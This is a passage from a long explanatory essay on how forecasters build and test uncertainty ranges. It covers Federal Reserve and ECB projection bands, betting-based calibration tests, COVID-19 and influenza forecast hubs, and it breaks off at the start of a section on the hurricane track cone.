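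The Federal Reserve could ask officials for their own ranges instead. Reifschneider and Tulip give two reasons for not doing so. In 2012 the committee tried to produce a single agreed forecast and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and agreeing on the risks as well would be harder. Psychologists have also found that people's ranges are regularly too narrow, even when the people are experts or have been warned about this tendency. So officials answer two multiple-choice questions about each variable: whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past 20 years, and whether the risks lean up, down or neither way. The Federal Reserve prints the answers below the chart, but they don't change the band.

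### What the tests found

The 70% figure holds only if the median is unbiased, errors are roughly bell-shaped and symmetric, and the next few years resemble the past 20. Reifschneider and Tulip tested the first two conditions on forecasts of 1996 to 2015. The table below shows their results for forecasts published in the fourth quarter. The last two columns compare the typical error three years ahead with the standard deviation of the outcomes, in percentage points.

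| | Inside the band, 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | Typical error, 3 years | Standard deviation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 71% | 63% | 75% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Unemployment | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Inflation (CPI) | 70% | 65% | 55% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short-term interest rate | 83% | 80% | 55% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Over all horizons, only 2 of the 56 shares they computed differ from 68% by more than chance would easily explain. They warn that the test is weak with so few independent outcomes. The test also checks the band against the same errors that set its width, so it can show whether errors are roughly bell-shaped, but not whether a band published in 1996 would have held the outcomes of the next 20 years. A few huge errors around 2008 may have widened the unemployment band enough that ordinary years fell easily inside it, which would explain the high shares for unemployment.

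The officials' own projections from late 2007 on also did well, with 72% of outcomes inside the band for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. But here too the band was based on errors through 2015, including those of the financial crisis. The bands available in 2007 were based on calmer years and were considerably narrower for growth and unemployment, so the share of outcomes inside the bands published at the time must have been lower.

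Interest rate forecasts failed the bias test. Forecasts made three years ahead overestimated short-term rates by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and 45% of outcomes fell outside the band, all of them below it. Reifschneider and Tulip still treat future forecasts as unbiased, arguing that forecasters learn from their mistakes. That may be right, although forecasters had been overestimating rates since the mid-1980s.

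More seriously, the last two columns of the table show that the typical error three years ahead is at least as large as the ordinary variation of the outcome. A forecaster who predicted the 1996–2015 average every year would have done as well or better, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because she would have needed to know that average in advance. The band is still useful at that horizon as a measure of how much the economy varies, but the median at its center carries little information.

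The width also depends heavily on which 20 years are in the window. Forecast errors shrank in the mid-1980s and grew again after 2008. Using a window that contains one financial crisis assumes that such crises come once in 20 years, but nobody knows how often they come. By December 2021 the window covered 2001–2020, including the first pandemic year. Compared with the 1996–2015 window, the one-year-ahead band for unemployment had widened from ±0.8 to ±1.0 points, while the band for inflation had narrowed slightly from ±0.98 to ±0.9, shortly before the largest inflation forecast error in decades.

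### December 2021, worked through

In December 2021, all 18 officials told the Federal Reserve that uncertainty about inflation was higher than usual. Fifteen thought the risks were on the upside, and three thought they were balanced. The Fed's published range for inflation was still symmetric and of average width.

Inflation in 2022 was 6.0%, according to the revised figure the Federal Reserve published in June 2025. This was 2.5 points above the top of the band and 2.8 points above the highest projection any official submitted. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a miss this large on the high side would happen about once in 13,000 years.

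The interval score for a 70% band is the band's width plus a penalty of 6.67 for each point by which the outcome falls outside it. The published band was 1.8 points wide and missed by 2.5 points, so it scores 1.8 + 6.67 × 2.5 = 18.5. The table compares it with three bands the Federal Reserve could have drawn.

| Band for 2022 inflation | Width | Score at the actual 6.0% | Score if inflation had been 2.6% |
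|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 1.7 to 3.5 | 1.8 | 18.5 | 1.8 |
| Upper half doubled, 1.7 to 4.4 | 2.7 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
| Top raised to the outcome, 1.7 to 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Symmetric and just wide enough, −0.8 to 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The symmetric band in the last row would have improved the score by 11.7 points in 2022 but worsened it by 5.0 in every ordinary year, so three ordinary years would have erased the gain. Doubling only the upper half of the band worsens the score by 0.9 in an ordinary year and would have improved it by 5.1 in 2022, enough to offset more than five ordinary years. The 2022 outcome would still have fallen far outside that band, but the officials' answers pointed to a band of this sort.

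However, nobody could have drawn it from those answers, because the questionnaire doesn't ask for amounts. An official who thinks uncertainty is 10% higher than usual ticks the same box as one who thinks it has tripled.

Officials' judgments about which way the risks lean aren't reliable either. In December 2020, those who saw downside risks to inflation outnumbered those who saw upside risks by a margin of nearly half the group. Inflation in 2021 then exceeded 5%. A range skewed to match their views would have leaned the wrong way that year, though it would have leaned the right way a year later. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a 2012 analysis that cast similar doubt on the accuracy of the Bank of England committee's judgments about lopsided risks.

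The other 2022 bands had mixed results. The growth band ran from 2.3% to 5.7%, and actual growth was 1.3%, a percentage point below the bottom of the band. Unemployment was 3.6%, close to the median projection of 3.5%. The same release's inflation bands for 2023 and 2024 both contained actual inflation, although it was above the median in both years. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, put inflation at about 3.6% in August 2026 and said that it had exceeded the 2% target for more than five years.

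### The rate the officials set themselves

The Federal Reserve also publishes a band for its own policy rate. In December 2021 the median official thought 0.9% would be appropriate at the end of 2022, and no official submitted a rate above about 1.1%. The error range was ±1.5 points, which would have put the lower end at −0.6%, so the Fed cut the band off at zero and showed 0 to 2.4%. The actual rate was 4.4%. Treated as a 70% band, it scores 2.4 + 6.67 × 2.0 = 15.7, nearly as bad as the inflation band.

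The Federal Reserve cautions that these figures are officials' views of the right policy, not forecasts of the most likely rate, and that the band is "not strictly consistent" with them. The caution is fair, because officials could have made the projection come true by holding the rate at 0.9% through the worst inflation in 40 years, even though that would have been terrible policy. The rate projection missed because the inflation projection missed, so scoring both counts one mistake twice.

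The rate projections may not last. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, submitted none in June and started a review of the Federal Reserve's communications (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, 2026). Hoffman, in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (2026), thinks Warsh is probably right that the chart of officials' rate projections is more trouble than it's worth. The other 18 officials still submitted projections in June (FRED Blog, *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026*, 2026), and the Federal Reserve released another set in September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

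The Federal Reserve would lose little accountability by dropping its interest-rate projections, since they are the hardest of its numbers to score. But officials don't directly choose growth, unemployment or inflation, and a central bank that stopped projecting them because it kept missing would end its forecast record just when that record had become informative.

### What one bad year does to the next band

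Staff move the window forward once a full year of new data is available. The errors for 2022 therefore entered in 2023 and will stay until 2042.

Large misses widen the range only moderately. If a 20-year window has a typical error of 0.9 points, and a miss of 3.4 (the gap between the December 2021 median and the outcome) replaces one average year, the typical error becomes √((19 × 0.9² + 3.4²)/20), or 1.16. The range widens by about 30%, from ±0.9 to ±1.2. A second miss of the same size, which is about as large as forecasters' late-2020 error for 2021, takes it to ±1.4. The actual increase should be somewhat larger, because staff measure errors on the CPI, which rose more than the PCE index in 2022.

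Even a band of ±1.4 points around the December 2021 median would have stopped at 4.0%, two points short of the outcome. The same band may be too wide for a quiet decade, whereas the Bank of England's fans became too narrow after one. A band based on a 20-year average can't fit both calm and troubled years, though it would give about the right coverage over a long period if the mix of the two stayed the same. Reifschneider and Tulip recommend treating the bands mainly as an illustration that the future is uncertain.

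### The European Central Bank's version

The European Central Bank (ECB) also builds its ranges from its past errors. For years it published a range whose total width was twice the average absolute error, which would hold about 58% of outcomes if the errors followed a bell curve. Its more recent charts show symmetric bands at 30%, 60% and 90%, and staff adjust the error record for outliers before computing the bands.

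This trimming of outliers is the main difference from the Federal Reserve's method, which counts every error in full. It stops one extreme year from inflating the bands for two decades. It hardly affects the 30% band, but it removes the unusual years that a 90% band is supposed to describe.

ECB staff have published reviews of how accurate their inflation projections were, but these check the central forecast, not the bands. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) notes that economists have repeatedly studied the calibration of the Bank of England's fan charts, while there is relatively little evidence for the Federal Reserve, the ECB or the Swiss National Bank.

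### Betting against the forecaster

An ordinary statistical test of such bands assumes that the checker fixed the number of forecasts in advance. But a central bank watches its forecasts as outcomes arrive, and worries about them after a bad run. Anyone who tests every quarter at the 5% level will eventually reject a good forecaster by chance.

E-values solve this by turning the test into a bet. The bettor starts with $1 and wagers, outcome by outcome, that the forecasts are miscalibrated. If the forecasts are calibrated, the odds are fair and no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%. The checker can therefore look at the total after each outcome, stop at any time, and reject the forecasts if it reaches $100.

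The bettor bets on the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome will land. If the forecaster is calibrated, that percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. She chooses a curve with a total area of 1 that is high where she expects outcomes to cluster, and after each outcome she multiplies her money by the curve's height at that percentile. Grob and colleagues use the beta family of curves, which can be U-shaped, humped or lopsided, and refit the curve to the earlier percentiles before each new bet.

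If the bettor thinks the ranges are too narrow, she might pick the U-shaped curve 1/(π√(z(1 − z))), where z is the percentile as a fraction. An outcome at the median multiplies her money by 0.64. An outcome at the 99th percentile multiplies it by 3.2, so four such outcomes in a row turn $1 into $105.

The bet pays only if the next error is of the kind the bettor expects. If the December 2021 inflation band is read as a bell curve with a spread of 0.9, the outcome in 2022, the year the forecasts failed most badly, would have multiplied the money of a bettor using the U-shaped curve by about 36. A bettor who had learned from calm years that the ranges were too wide would have chosen a humped curve. With a typical one, 6z(1 − z), she would have kept only about a two-thousandth of her money after that one outcome.

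Overlapping forecasts make the test weaker. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, the method splits the record into 12 series, each containing every twelfth forecast, and bets on each separately. It then averages the highest totals reached in the 12 series. Combining the series this way raises the threshold for rejection at the 1% level from $100 to about $675.

### What the bets found

Grob and colleagues tested their own forecasting models, not any central bank's published ranges. The models included a simple no-change forecast, Bayesian vector autoregressions (which predict many economic series jointly) and a machine-learning method called a distributional random forest. Each model predicted monthly consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The test period began in 1986 for the United States, around 2000 for Switzerland and 2010 for the euro area, and ended in April 2025.

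The Bayesian models were overconfident in most regions and at most horizons. In the US data, the evidence against them accumulated during the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when the bettor's total reached at least 10¹⁵. In the euro area, the bettor's totals stayed flat while inflation was stable, then rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. For one version's three-month-ahead forecasts, the total had passed the rejection threshold by mid-2021, while inflation was still rising.

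The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional full-sample test, did not reject the Bayesian models' one-month forecasts in either region. In such a test, good years can hide a short bad episode, as with the Bank of England's fans. Opposite errors can also cancel out, as they did for a US factor model, which summarizes many series in a few common trends. Its one-month ranges were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The full-sample test gave it a p-value of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but the bettor's total had reached about 10⁴ in the 1990s. The total then fell because the ranges had become too narrow while the bettor was still betting that they were too wide, not because the forecasts had improved.

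The simplest models, including the no-change forecast and a model that extrapolates inflation from its own recent past, were often the best calibrated. But the one-month-ahead forecasts from both were miscalibrated in the US in the 1990s and in the euro area during the pandemic inflation. For Switzerland, the models ranked about the same in accuracy as they did for the US, with slightly smaller errors.

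Another simple model, the rolling mean, centers each forecast on an average of past inflation. It was clearly miscalibrated at every horizon in the US data. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the evidence against it grew to about 10³⁴ during calm periods and dropped sharply in 2008–2009 and 2021–2023. This pattern would appear if the ranges were too wide in ordinary years but needed in a crisis.

A central bank would need many years to run this test on its own ranges. Grob and colleagues place no bets on the first ten outcomes, because the bettor needs some history to fit a curve. They had 470 monthly forecasts for the US, but a bank that checked only its December projection for the following year would get one outcome a year and would place its first bet in the eleventh year.

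## COVID-19 forecasts in the United States and Europe

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams published forecast ranges every week for every US state, and within a month the reported deaths and cases showed whether each range had contained the outcome. This produced a far larger record than any central bank's, although a single new variant could make thousands of forecasts wrong at once.

### The projections of spring 2020

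The best-known early projections came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its model projected daily deaths in each state up to four months ahead, with a 95% range for each day. White House officials cited it at press conferences in March 2020. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the ranges with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University reported. The table gives the results for one-day-ahead forecasts.

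| Forecast for | States inside the 95% range | Deaths below the range | Deaths above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| March 31 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| April 1 | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| April 2 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| April 17 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| May 2 | 45% | 47% | 8% |

About 5% of states should have had death counts outside the forecast range, but between 51% and 76% did in the first four days. The direction of the misses also changed from one day to the next, so simply shifting the forecasts up or down would not have fixed them. Newer data did not help much either. In the 25 states where deaths on March 31 were above the range, the errors of forecasts made one day ahead closely tracked those of forecasts made two days ahead.

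IHME revised the model several times in April, and coverage rose to between 74% and 100% because the ranges became much wider. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts. On May 2 IHME released a major update with narrower ranges, and coverage dropped sharply again. Two days later, outcomes in only 23% of states fell within the forecast ranges.

Marchant and colleagues treated the model as a black box, so they could only document the March failure, but they found a likely reason for the one in May. IHME had begun to smooth the death counts before fitting its model, replacing each cumulative count with a three-day moving average and repeating this ten times. A range fitted to smoothed data shows how uncertain the trend is but leaves out most of the day-to-day variation around it, including the backlogs that states report after a weekend. If the trend is 50 deaths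 a day, give or take 5, a state may still report 30 on Sunday and 75 on Tuesday. IHME's modelers said they cared about the trend, which is reasonable to forecast, but hospitals have to staff for each day, and the published range was for daily deaths.

### A common format for every team

In early April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Any team could submit forecasts, using any method. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the archive held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

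The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's rules mattered more than its size. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) describes them. Each team forecasting deaths submitted the same 23 quantiles for each state and week, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, which give a median and 11 ranges with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. Submissions were due weekly and went into a public archive, so any later change to a forecast would be visible. Teams submitted or corrected about 6% of files more than a day late, and had to attest that they were fixing a coding error and had used no newer data. A team with several models had to name in advance the one that would count. The hub also announced that it would judge the forecasts against the Johns Hopkins counts.

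The hub added two forecasts of its own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline's median was the latest week's number, and its range came from the size of past weekly changes. The ensemble combined all the complete submissions. At first the hub averaged them at each quantile, and from late July 2020 it took the median instead. With the median method, for example, the ensemble's 97.5th percentile for deaths in Ohio was the middle value of the teams' 97.5th percentiles for Ohio. CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

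### The weighted interval score

With 11 ranges per forecast, the hub needed one number to sum them up. It used the weighted interval score set out by Bracher and colleagues. Write m for the median, y for the outcome, K for the number of ranges, a for the probability that a range leaves outside, and S for that range's interval score. Then

WIS = 1/(K + ½) × [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (a/2) × S]

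Lower scores are better. The interval score adds 2/a for each point by which the outcome misses the range. The weight here is a/2, which cancels that factor, so each point outside a range adds the same amount whether the range is 50% or 98%.

The score has three parts: spread, which reflects the width of the ranges; underprediction, the penalty for outcomes above the forecast; and overprediction, the penalty for outcomes below it. Cramer and colleagues swap the last two labels in their worked example. The split shows whether a poor score came from wide ranges or from misses, and in which direction the forecasts missed.

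Suppose two made-up teams forecast a state's weekly deaths, each with a median of 100. The narrow team's 50% range is 80 to 130, and its 95% range is 40 to 220. The wide team's ranges are 60 to 180 and 20 to 300. The narrow team's spread is (0.25 × 50 + 0.025 × 180)/2.5, or 6.8. If 240 people die, its underprediction penalty is the sum of half the distance from the median (70), the distance above the 50% range (110) and the distance above the 95% range (20), divided by 2.5, or 200/2.5 = 80.

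| Deaths | Team | Spread | Underprediction | Overprediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Narrow | 6.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 110 | Wide | 14.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| 240 | Narrow | 6.8 | 80.0 | 0 | 86.8 |
| 240 | Wide | 14.8 | 52.0 | 0 | 66.8 |
| 30 | Narrow | 6.8 | 0 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| 30 | Wide | 14.8 | 0 | 26.0 | 40.8 |

The team with wide ranges scores 8 points worse in an ordinary week and 20 points better in a surge, so it does better overall only if surges like this make up more than two weeks in seven.

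Other proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centered on 60 with a narrower one centered on 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and it favors the first forecast because its longer tail made 190 slightly less implausible. The weighted interval score favors the second, which was closer, with a better score of 88.9 against 105.3 in the figures corrected by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) in *Correction*. They argue that a hospital would also have preferred the second forecast, because its pessimistic case (the 95th percentile) was 128 beds and the first's was 118. Someone who mainly wanted to know how often the extreme quantiles failed might prefer the logarithmic score.

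The weighted interval score grows with the numbers being forecast, so a raw average mostly reflects large states and weeks with high counts. Evaluators therefore divide each model's score by the baseline model's and adjust for which weeks and states the team covered. A relative score below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They included the 28 models that had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks. Eighteen, including the hub's ensemble, beat the baseline. The table shows a selection.

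| Model | Inside the 50% range | Inside the 95% range | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| IHME-SEIR | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| Hub baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |

Every model's 95% ranges contained the actual outcome less than 95% of the time, and half the models' ranges did so less than 80% of the time. The ensemble had the best score, and its coverage was close to the target at both levels. The baseline's coverage was nearly as good, but the ensemble had about 39% less error.

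IHME's ranges were still much too narrow, even though they now covered weekly totals, in which most weekend reporting effects disappear. It still beat the baseline comfortably, as did the University of Southern California's model, whose 95% ranges missed the outcome almost half the time. Both models' central forecasts were good, and the score adds no extra penalty for a miss outside a range that should almost never fail. A planner who treated the upper end of those ranges as a worst case would have repeatedly seen outcomes exceed it, despite the models' respectable ranks.

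The ensemble's 90% figure combines all four horizons. For most models, coverage hardly changed between one week and four, although the error was about 76% larger at four weeks. Teams were therefore widening their ranges roughly as fast as their forecasts got worse. Eleven models had a better average score than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. Two teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their scores at 20 weeks were about three to four times as high as at one week, mostly because deaths rose in ways their ranges did not cover.

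The ensemble had the best forecast for a given state and week less often than any other model. It scored best overall because it was rarely bad, ranking in the top half more than 75% of the time, while some of the models with narrow ranges swung between the top quarter and the bottom quarter. Combining forecasts helped more here than it does for the Federal Reserve's pool of forecasters, because the epidemic models differed more from one another.

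Models did worse at some points in the pandemic than their averages suggest. Cramer and colleagues also looked at individual waves, such as the summer of 2020 in the South and the Delta variant's spread in 2021, and found that models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

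### Cases, and the failure at turning points

Forecasts of cases did considerably worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between late July 2020 and December 2021. That count exaggerates the evidence, because about 9.4 million of the forecasts were for individual counties and all of them covered the same 73 weeks of a single epidemic.

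Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at the state level, and 11 did at the national level. The models' 95% ranges contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% ranges contained more than 36%. Only LNQ-ens1 had 95% ranges that contained at least 90% of outcomes at the county, state and national levels. Its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, which might have changed its record.

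CDC also computed coverage while it was publishing the forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even one week ahead. Coverage dropped below 50% again as cases rose in the Delta and Omicron waves. In the last case forecasts CDC posted, in December 2021, case counts in most states and territories fell outside the 95% range at every horizon, and the ensemble's score was its worst to date.

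Much of this happens because models extend recent trends, so they lag when the trend changes. Suppose a state has had about 10,000 cases a week for two months, and a new variant then makes cases grow by 50% a week. After four weeks the state has about 50,600 cases a week. A model fitted only to the flat weeks puts its median near 10,000 and, if past weekly changes were small, may put the top of its range near 14,000. A week or two later it extends the growth, just as immunity or caution begins to slow the spread. Lopez and colleagues found this lag when they classified each state's weeks as rising, peak, falling or trough, using estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting. The models predicted an increase most often at the peak.

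The hub's baseline always predicted no change, and the width of its ranges came from past experience, as with a central bank's error-based band. It still beat most teams when cases were rising or falling. Its ranges were wider, and the teams had been too confident that trends would continue when they were about to change.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because reported cases rise before deaths do, so forecasters could use case counts as an early signal. Ordinary surveillance data offered no such signal for cases, and experiments with internet searches and wastewater gave modest or mixed gains. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period. The ranges were least reliable when a surge was coming, which is when an accurate forecast would have been most useful.

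Cramer and colleagues explain why scoring only the turning points would backfire. If only surges counted, the best strategy would be to predict a surge every week, because false alarms would go unscored. Fair scoring has to include the weeks without a surge, so a forecaster who misses every surge can still end up with a decent average.

CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because their coverage had repeatedly been low. Unlike the Bank of England with its fan charts, CDC withdrew a forecast because its own calibration figures were poor. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom work at CDC, later published the whole record. They conclude that health officials should not rely on case forecasts alone, but that the forecasts can still help alongside data on hospital admissions and deaths.

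### The European hub

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the European Union's health agency, supported a similar hub from March 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers the hub's first year of weekly forecasts for 32 countries. The hub collected forecasts from 48 models and compared 29 of them with its ensemble. The ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. Its median score relative to a no-change baseline was 0.71, where lower is better. The typical model scored 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline.

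In Europe, as in the United States, forecasts of cases got worse the further ahead they went, while forecasts of deaths worsened much less. The ensemble's relative score for cases worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, and its score for deaths from 0.69 to 0.76. The 95% ranges for deaths had about the right coverage at every horizon. The ranges for cases were well calibrated one week ahead but increasingly too narrow after that. One reason is that a person with COVID-19 typically infects others within a week, so a four-week forecast spans several rounds of infection, and a change in one round affects the later ones.

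The clearest evidence on how to combine models also comes from Europe. The European hub averaged its submissions at first, but anomalous ones made the ranges extremely wide, so it switched to the median in July 2021. If five teams give 150, 180, 200, 260 and, because of a coding error, 5,000 as the 97.5th percentile for deaths, the mean is 1,158 and the median is 200. When the hub's researchers recomputed the whole year both ways, the mean scored 1.81 relative to the baseline for deaths one week ahead and the median scored 0.61 (lower is better). Giving more weight to models with better records made little difference to the median.

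In response to these results, CDC withdrew its case forecasts, while the European agency kept citing the hub's forecasts in its weekly reports and told readers that those for cases were more uncertain than those for deaths. The European approach kept a useful one-week forecast public, but its general caution didn't tell readers how much to widen a 95% range at four weeks. Publishing the actual coverage at each horizon beside the forecast would have served readers better than either agency's approach.

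### Forecasts that change the outcome

An alarming forecast may lead people to stay home or a governor to close schools, and the surge may then never come. Cramer and colleagues call this a "feedback loop" and count it among the basic difficulties of forecasting an epidemic. Such a forecast would score badly because it helped prevent the surge it predicted.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose that a city would have 1,000 hospital admissions next month without any warning, and that for every 100 admissions in the published forecast, enough people stay home to prevent 40. A forecast of 1,000 prevents 400 and looks 400 too high. A forecast of 714 prevents 286 and comes true. The US hub asked for forecasts of this kind, "unconditional" predictions that covered every way in which policy and behavior might change. In practice, most teams assumed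 some particular course of behavior, often without saying so, and only 7 of the 28 death models explicitly assumed that behavior would change. The teams had little choice, since nobody knew how many admissions or deaths a published forecast would prevent.

Nobody knows how much people's reactions to the forecasts distorted the scores, but this feedback can't explain the main failure, which was that the hubs' forecasts were too low while cases and deaths were climbing. A forecast that prompts people to take precautions tends to come out too high. Feedback could account for some of the overprediction during declines, when people had already reacted to the surge, but models that simply extend the recent trend would make the same error without it. A modeler who blames a missed peak on the public heeding the warning should be able to point to a forecast that was too high before the peak.

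Forecasters usually keep the horizon short so that people and governments have less time to react. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* collected forecasts up to four weeks ahead in late 2020 but focused its evaluation on the first two weeks, because changes in restrictions affect those less. Its successor, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covered early 2021. With restrictions fairly stable, many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they still struggled with the rebound in cases that the Alpha variant caused in March.

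### Keeping scenarios apart from forecasts

Officials deciding whom to vaccinate needed to look more than four weeks ahead, so American modelers started a separate scenario hub in December 2020, as the first vaccines arrived. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes how organizers chose two uncertain influences on the epidemic, such as vaccination rates and the arrival of a new variant, and set out combinations of them. Every team then made probabilistic projections for each combination, 3 to 24 months ahead. By mid-2023 the hub had completed 16 rounds, 11 of which included vaccination. The June 2023 round had six scenarios and covered two years.

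*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance from a network of academics and health officials, treats the distinction between forecasts and scenarios as a condition for using models well in an outbreak. Anyone can score a forecast as soon as the data arrive, but a scenario, like those the Bank of England published in 2026, can be tested only if its assumptions come true. Comparing scenarios, however, can answer questions that a forecast can't, such as how many admissions a booster campaign would prevent. Projections lose their value when a publisher lets readers take a scenario for a forecast while it looks accurate, then calls it a scenario again after a miss.

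CDC's seasonal outlook falls between a forecast and a scenario. In August 2024 the agency's experts estimated that the coming winter's combined peak of hospitalizations for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common virus that is dangerous to infants and the elderly) would likely be similar to or lower than the previous winter's. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* says the outlook offered potential scenarios and "was not intended as a prediction or a forecast". But an unconditional statement that something will likely happen is a forecast. CDC deserves credit for comparing the outlook with the season's data anyway, although it put no number on "likely".

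### Influenza and COVID-19 since the pandemic

CDC has run its FluSight contest since 2013 and now uses the hub's format. About 30 teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. CDC combines the submissions by taking the median at each quantile. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored three seasons of forecasts. The table shows how often outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges.

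| Season | Ensemble, national | Baseline, national | Ensemble, states | Baseline, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81% | 64% | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 91% | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 92% | 71% | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's coverage has been close to 95% in the two latest seasons, though each national figure is based on only about 20 weeks of overlapping forecasts. The 2024–25 season was harder to forecast, with several peaks and rapid changes. The baseline's national coverage fell by 14 points that season, while the ensemble's did not fall. The baseline's average score was 78% higher than the ensemble's nationally and 66% higher for states.

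In 2024–25, the 50% ranges were too wide, unlike the 95% ranges, and contained 70% of national outcomes and 61% of state outcomes. Admissions fell both near the median and far from it more often than the ensemble implied. Widening every range would make coverage more accurate at the 95% level but less accurate at the 50% level. The Bank of England's inflation fan charts showed a similar pattern.

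Forecasts are still weakest at turning points. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the 95% ranges of nine models, including the ensemble, covered the actual outcome more than 90% of the time, and that coverage was lowest in the week of December 30, 2023, when admissions peaked.

Frutos and colleagues also tested whether CDC should give more weight to models that had done well in the previous two, four or six weeks. Some weighted version beat the plain median in every season, but it was a different one each time. The weighted median trained on six weeks of data beat the plain median in the first two seasons and did worse in the third. In 2022–23, the weighted averages did far worse for national admissions, with scores 2.3 to 3.6 times the plain median's. CDC would have had to know in advance which version to pick, so keeping the plain median was sensible.

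Individual models still tend to be overconfident. Carnegie Mellon Delphi Group's *season summary 2025*, a review of flu and COVID-19 forecasts for 2024–25, concludes that most teams set their extreme quantiles too close together. A single model can still beat the ensemble over a season, but it is hard to identify that model in advance. For flu, the best model had an average score of 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8 (lower is better).

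RespiCast, a European successor to the COVID-19 hub, has collected forecasts of flu-like illness and other acute respiratory infections in 26 countries since 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat the baseline, and its ranges were fairly reliable but generally a little too narrow.

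*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the longest record, which covers ten seasons up to 2024–25. No type of model was consistently best, but CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice with prompt scoring may improve forecasters, but the same pattern would appear if weaker teams dropped out sooner.

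CDC continued its weekly flu forecasts through the 2025–26 season. In November 2026, it was again publishing forecasts of hospital admissions and of the share of emergency department visits due to flu, according to CDC's *flu forecasting* (2026). CDC evaluates the forecasts after each season, and the latest published scores are for 2024–25.

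## The US hurricane track cone and rain forecasts

Four times a day, the National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, forecasts the position and top wind speed of every Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm at eight points over the next five days. Since 2002 it has also drawn a cone around the forecast track. Like the Federal Reserve's band, the cone is based on the size of earlier errors, but the Center has thousands of past errors to use and its forecasts have kept improving.

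### How the Center sizes the cone

Staff measure how far each past forecast position was from the storm's actual center. For each forecast horizon, they find the radius that would have contained two-thirds of the errors from the previous five seasons. They draw a circle of that radius around each position in a new forecast, and the cone outlines the area these circles sweep out along the track.

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* lists the 2026 radii, which are based on forecast errors from 2021–2025. The table compares them with the 2024 radii (National Hurricane Center, 2024). The last column gives the average Atlantic error in 2025, from *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). All figures are in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles).

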